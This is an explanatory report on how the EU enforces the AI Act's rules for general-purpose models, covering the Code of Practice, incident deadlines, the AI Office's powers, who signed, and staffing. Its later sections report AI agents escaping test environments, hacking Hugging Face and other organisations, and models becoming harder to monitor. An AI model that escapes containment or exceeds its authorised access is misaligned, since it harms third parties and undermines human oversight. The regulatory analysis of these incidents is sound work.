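Alder records all of this in a model report for the AI Office, normally by the time it places the model on the market. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators. The European Commission accepts that this field is young and will take that into account when it enforces the rules.

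The weakness is that Alder sets its own limit. A company under commercial pressure could set a lenient one or choose tests its model is likely to pass. The AI Office can challenge either choice, but only if it understands the evaluations well enough to notice.

The Code therefore also covers who inside the company is responsible for the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. At Alder, a board committee might oversee the work, the executives in charge of research own the risks, a separate risk team support and monitor them, and auditors check that the process works. All four need enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk team without computing power, for instance, could not run its own tests.

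### Reporting serious incidents

The Act requires reports "without undue delay". The Code replaces this with fixed deadlines, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
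| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The harm can be indirect. If a hospital used a product built on Alder's model and a patient died after the model gave a wrong dose, Alder would have ten days from learning of the model's part in the death to send its first report. In practice, Alder would depend on the hospital or the product's maker to tell it.

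A harder case is a model that breaks into another organisation's computers without causing any of the listed harms. The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", including cyberattacks, but it is unclear from the wording whether this covers attacks by the model or only attacks on it.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected. The request for the number suggests that the companies' reports had not given the Commission a full picture.

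Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify providers' compute figures and test results. The criticism is fair, because a provider that underestimated its compute might never notify the Commission, and the AI Office would then have to find the model itself.

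## Showing and enforcing compliance: the Code of Practice and the AI Office's powers

The AI Office relies heavily on what providers say about themselves, so it needs something to compare their accounts with. The Code of Practice fills this role for companies that sign it. Since August 2026, the office has had legal powers it can use with companies that haven't signed and with signatories whose answers fall short.

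### Sioli's account of the Code

At CSIS, Sioli called the Code a "voluntary mechanism". She said that independent experts wrote it, the Commission and the member states endorsed it, and more than 25 companies had signed it. She said it was "like a checklist" that signatories follow when they place a model on the market, which gives her office "an indication" that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance in another way, and her staff will have to ask them more questions.

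This is mostly accurate, though she said there were 17 experts, and the European Commission says that 13 led the drafting. The experts held three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants.

"Checklist" describes the documentation chapter well, but not the safety chapter, where each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk and the AI Office has to judge whether that limit is reasonable.

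### What a signature is worth

Under the Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that it meets the duties the standard covers. The Act reserves this legal presumption for harmonised standards, so the Commission can treat a company's signature on the Code as good evidence of compliance and still find a breach. The Code also leaves out the training-data summary that the Act requires, so a company could keep every commitment in the Code and still break the Act.

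Sioli said signing the Code creates "a certain trust that goes in both directions". She reasoned that signatories have shown willingness and know the Code well because they helped to shape it. But her office cannot tell from this what a company will do when compliance becomes expensive.

Still, the trust has had some practical value. Until August 2026, the European Commission treated signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith. It also focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, which makes supervision more predictable for them. If the Commission fines a provider, the Act requires it to take commitments under the Code into account.

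Companies that sign the Code of Practice can still receive formal requests from the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and they volunteered documents after their models broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

### Signatories, a partial signatory and a refuser

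Sioli told Caroli that the leading providers "have all signed" the Code of Practice, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Meta had refused a month earlier. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the signatories at the end of July 2026 also included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta still had not signed, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) calls it the notable exception among leading Western labs.

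| | Anthropic | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | All three | Safety and security | None |
| Documentation and copyright | Can rely on the Code | Must show compliance another way | Must show compliance another way |
| Safety duties for systemic-risk models | Can rely on the Code | Can rely on the Code | Must show compliance another way |
| Training-data summary | Must publish | Must publish | Must publish |

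Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A related objection is that a voluntary code becomes binding in practice once the regulator measures everyone against it. The Commission's guidelines give this some support, since they suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. As Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the guidelines also state that non-signatories should expect more requests for information.

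Sioli answered that nobody has to follow the Code, which "just simplifies things for everybody". She said the extra questions are "not anything particularly unfriendly", because her staff have more information to process when a company doesn't follow the Code.

She is right about the law, but the Code still puts pressure on companies that don't sign it. Suppose Alder, the invented company, has not signed and reports a death involving its model after 20 days. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and Alder could argue that 20 days was reasonable. But the AI Office would know that signatories have ten days, so Alder would have to explain why it needed twice as long. A company with a good explanation can win that argument, so the Code is not binding on companies that haven't signed.

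### The year without enforcement

Providers had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. During that year the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It planned to continue them after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where talks were not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative.

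The Commission also meant to rely on its scientific panel. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that alerts from the panel would help the AI Office monitor models from August 2025. But when the European Commission announced the start of enforcement a year later, it said the panel had "recently held its first meeting", so the panel can have done little to fill the enforcement gap.

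Outsiders cannot easily tell what the dialogues achieved on safety. Anyone can check the training-data summaries, and these are a discouraging sign because the largest providers published theirs only when enforcement was close.

### The powers since August 2026

Suppose a hospital warns the AI Office that Alder's model can guide an amateur into the hospital's network. The office would normally begin by requesting documents, such as Alder's model report and test results. If Alder did not reply, the Commission could send another request, and Alder would risk a fine for ignoring that too, according to Euractiv.

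If the documents did not settle the matter, the office could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An alert from the scientific panel can also lead to an evaluation. Alder would have to provide access through an API or other technical means, which can include access to the source code. The detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, cover the means of access, the choice of experts and a provider's right to respond before a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

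If the evaluation confirmed the danger, the Commission could require Alder to reduce it. Alder might offer to restrict the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers. The Commission could make that offer legally binding and close the matter, a procedure that Christoph compares to settlements in EU competition law.

In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These measures work well for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch off access, but they would be much less effective for a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

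The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. If Alder had a turnover of €300 million, 3% would be €9 million, so the maximum would be €15 million, or 5% of its turnover.

Christoph also describes a lower maximum fine, 1% or €7.5 million, for providers that refuse information or access. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101, which covers model providers, sets the 3% maximum for those failures too. The lower figures come from Article 99, where they apply to misleading answers to national authorities and certification bodies.

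Sioli told the Parliament's internal market committee on 6 May 2026 that from 2 August the Commission could request information, access models for evaluation and impose fines of up to 3%. Agence Europe quotes her as adding, "In extreme cases, we may also restrict the availability of the model". Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, went a little further in September, saying it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

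### What Sioli told Parliament about Mythos

The May hearing was about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had then given only to selected organisations. LaCasse reported that Sioli told the committee her office had talked with Anthropic but had not obtained access to the model. She nonetheless referred to "our analysis of the model", which must have relied on what Anthropic had published or told her staff. She said the model had "significant capabilities" and that its skill in cyberattack was linked to a general improvement in its abilities. She expected other models to catch up soon and to put pressure on Europe's "capacity to defend".

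She also said that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August if it wanted to operate in the EU. Because it had signed the Code, she hoped that if it released Mythos to the general public, it would have taken all the precautions it had promised.

Members of the committee thought the rules were inadequate. Leila Chaibi of The Left asked whether the rules could deal with open-source models of similar ability, which developers in China or elsewhere might release within six to twelve months. José Cepeda, a Spanish Socialist, pointed out that the AI Act does not cover military systems, and Sioli confirmed this. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, asked whether the EU had the money and skills to defend itself. Despina Spanou replied for the Commission that the existing framework was "designed to be future-proof" and that the EU now had to implement it properly.

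In June, after months of requests, Anthropic agreed to give the EU access, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reported that the company offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Also in June, the US government temporarily made Anthropic block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models.

By the hearing on 14 July, the question was therefore who in Europe could count on using such models. Sioli said that the Commission's new action plan on cybersecurity and AI contained "a blueprint to organize access to the models", including the choice of "trusted users". According to White, she told the committee that the issue was one of "technological sovereignty and security" as well as competition. Such access would let European organisations use a model to find and repair their own security flaws. It is separate from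 the AI Office's right to inspect a model, and the AI Act does not oblige a company to sell to anyone.

### Can the AI Office inspect a model that Europeans cannot buy?

In May, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it once the enforcement powers began. That was a confident reading of the law, because the powers apply to providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing that model on the EU market. If Anthropic had kept Mythos entirely out of Europe, the AI Office could have questioned the company about the Claude models it sold there but would have had a weak case for demanding access to Mythos.

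A company can, however, place a model on the market without releasing it to the public. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that, under the Act, supplying the model "for distribution or use" in the EU in the course of a commercial activity is enough, even if it is free of charge. The definition sets no minimum number of customers. By July, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws. If one of them was a European bank that used Mythos through an API, the model was arguably already on the EU market. Anthropic could reply that a preview for security teams is a test and not a commercial supply.

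If that argument about the bank is right, the precautions Sioli hoped for were already due, and Anthropic could not put them off until a general release.

Two other rules could bring a withheld model under the Act. First, under recital 97, if Anthropic built Mythos into a code-checking product and sold that product in Europe, the model would also count as placed on the market. Bird & Bird notes that the guidelines quote this rule but do not explain its limits. Second, under the guidelines, some internal use counts as placing a model on the market.

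The Act is less clear about a model still in development. The duties to notify the Commission and assess risks can begin well before release, but Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. These provisions are probably consistent if the early duties apply only to companies that plan to release their models in the EU. On that reading, a company with no such plan could use a dangerous model in California for a year, and the AI Office would know only what the company chose to disclose.

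The committee members were right about the hardest case. The Act regulates access to the European market, but someone could attack a European hospital with a powerful model that is not on sale in Europe.

The question has become less urgent for Mythos itself, because Anthropic has since published a training-data summary that covers Mythos 5.1. The Act requires such a summary for models on the EU market.

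### Models that escape during testing

The exemption for testing became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

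Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such incidents outside the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed environment (MLex, 2026). The Act's definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on the market, because the exemption covers only what happens before that. The companies would also have to explain why their duty to assess and reduce risks from a model's development did not include keeping it contained. The lawyers' case is much stronger if the model was never meant for release in Europe.

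### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions had not gone to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. This supports Sioli's claim that companies that cooperate get fewer questions, although Virkkunen was talking about dialogue rather than signing the Code. The questions covered protection against theft, outside evaluators' access, and how companies monitor a model's use after release. In October, according to Constantin, Virkkunen said the Commission was also asking whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

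Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be premature in the legal sense, because requests for information precede a possible formal investigation, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains.

On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Uuk writes that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their safety practices since the incidents, and also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

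No evaluation, formal proceeding or fine against a model provider had become public by early December, only four months into enforcement. Christoph notes that in the first year of enforcing the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms, the Commission opened several cases but issued no fines. Virkkunen and Regnier have made the main public statements about enforcement since August. Sioli's last reported remarks on the subject are from the July hearing.

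### Does the office have enough people?

In April 2026, Politico reported that officials inside the AI Office thought it too small and too low in the EU hierarchy to handle a major crisis, according to LaCasse. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff at the end of July, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants the office to use its powers early, said only about 35 people work on enforcement. Her figure seems to count just one of the two teams. Evaluating a dangerous model is also part of enforcement, so the combined total of 72 is a fairer upper estimate, though some of those people also deal with AI systems.

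Touzet wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This makes sense for safety, but it would leave fewer people to check whether other companies meet their documentation and copyright duties.

The Commission has replied to such doubts by pointing to help from outside the office. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen told Parliament that ENISA supports both DG Connect, the office's parent department, and DG Connect's cybersecurity unit. The scientific panel has 60 experts. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become the office's lead scientific adviser.

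The office also advertised 40 jobs in August for technical, legal and operational staff, according to De Biase (2026), in *L'AI Office si rafforza*. The Commission has separately proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 went to the two teams, they would have 110 people. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.
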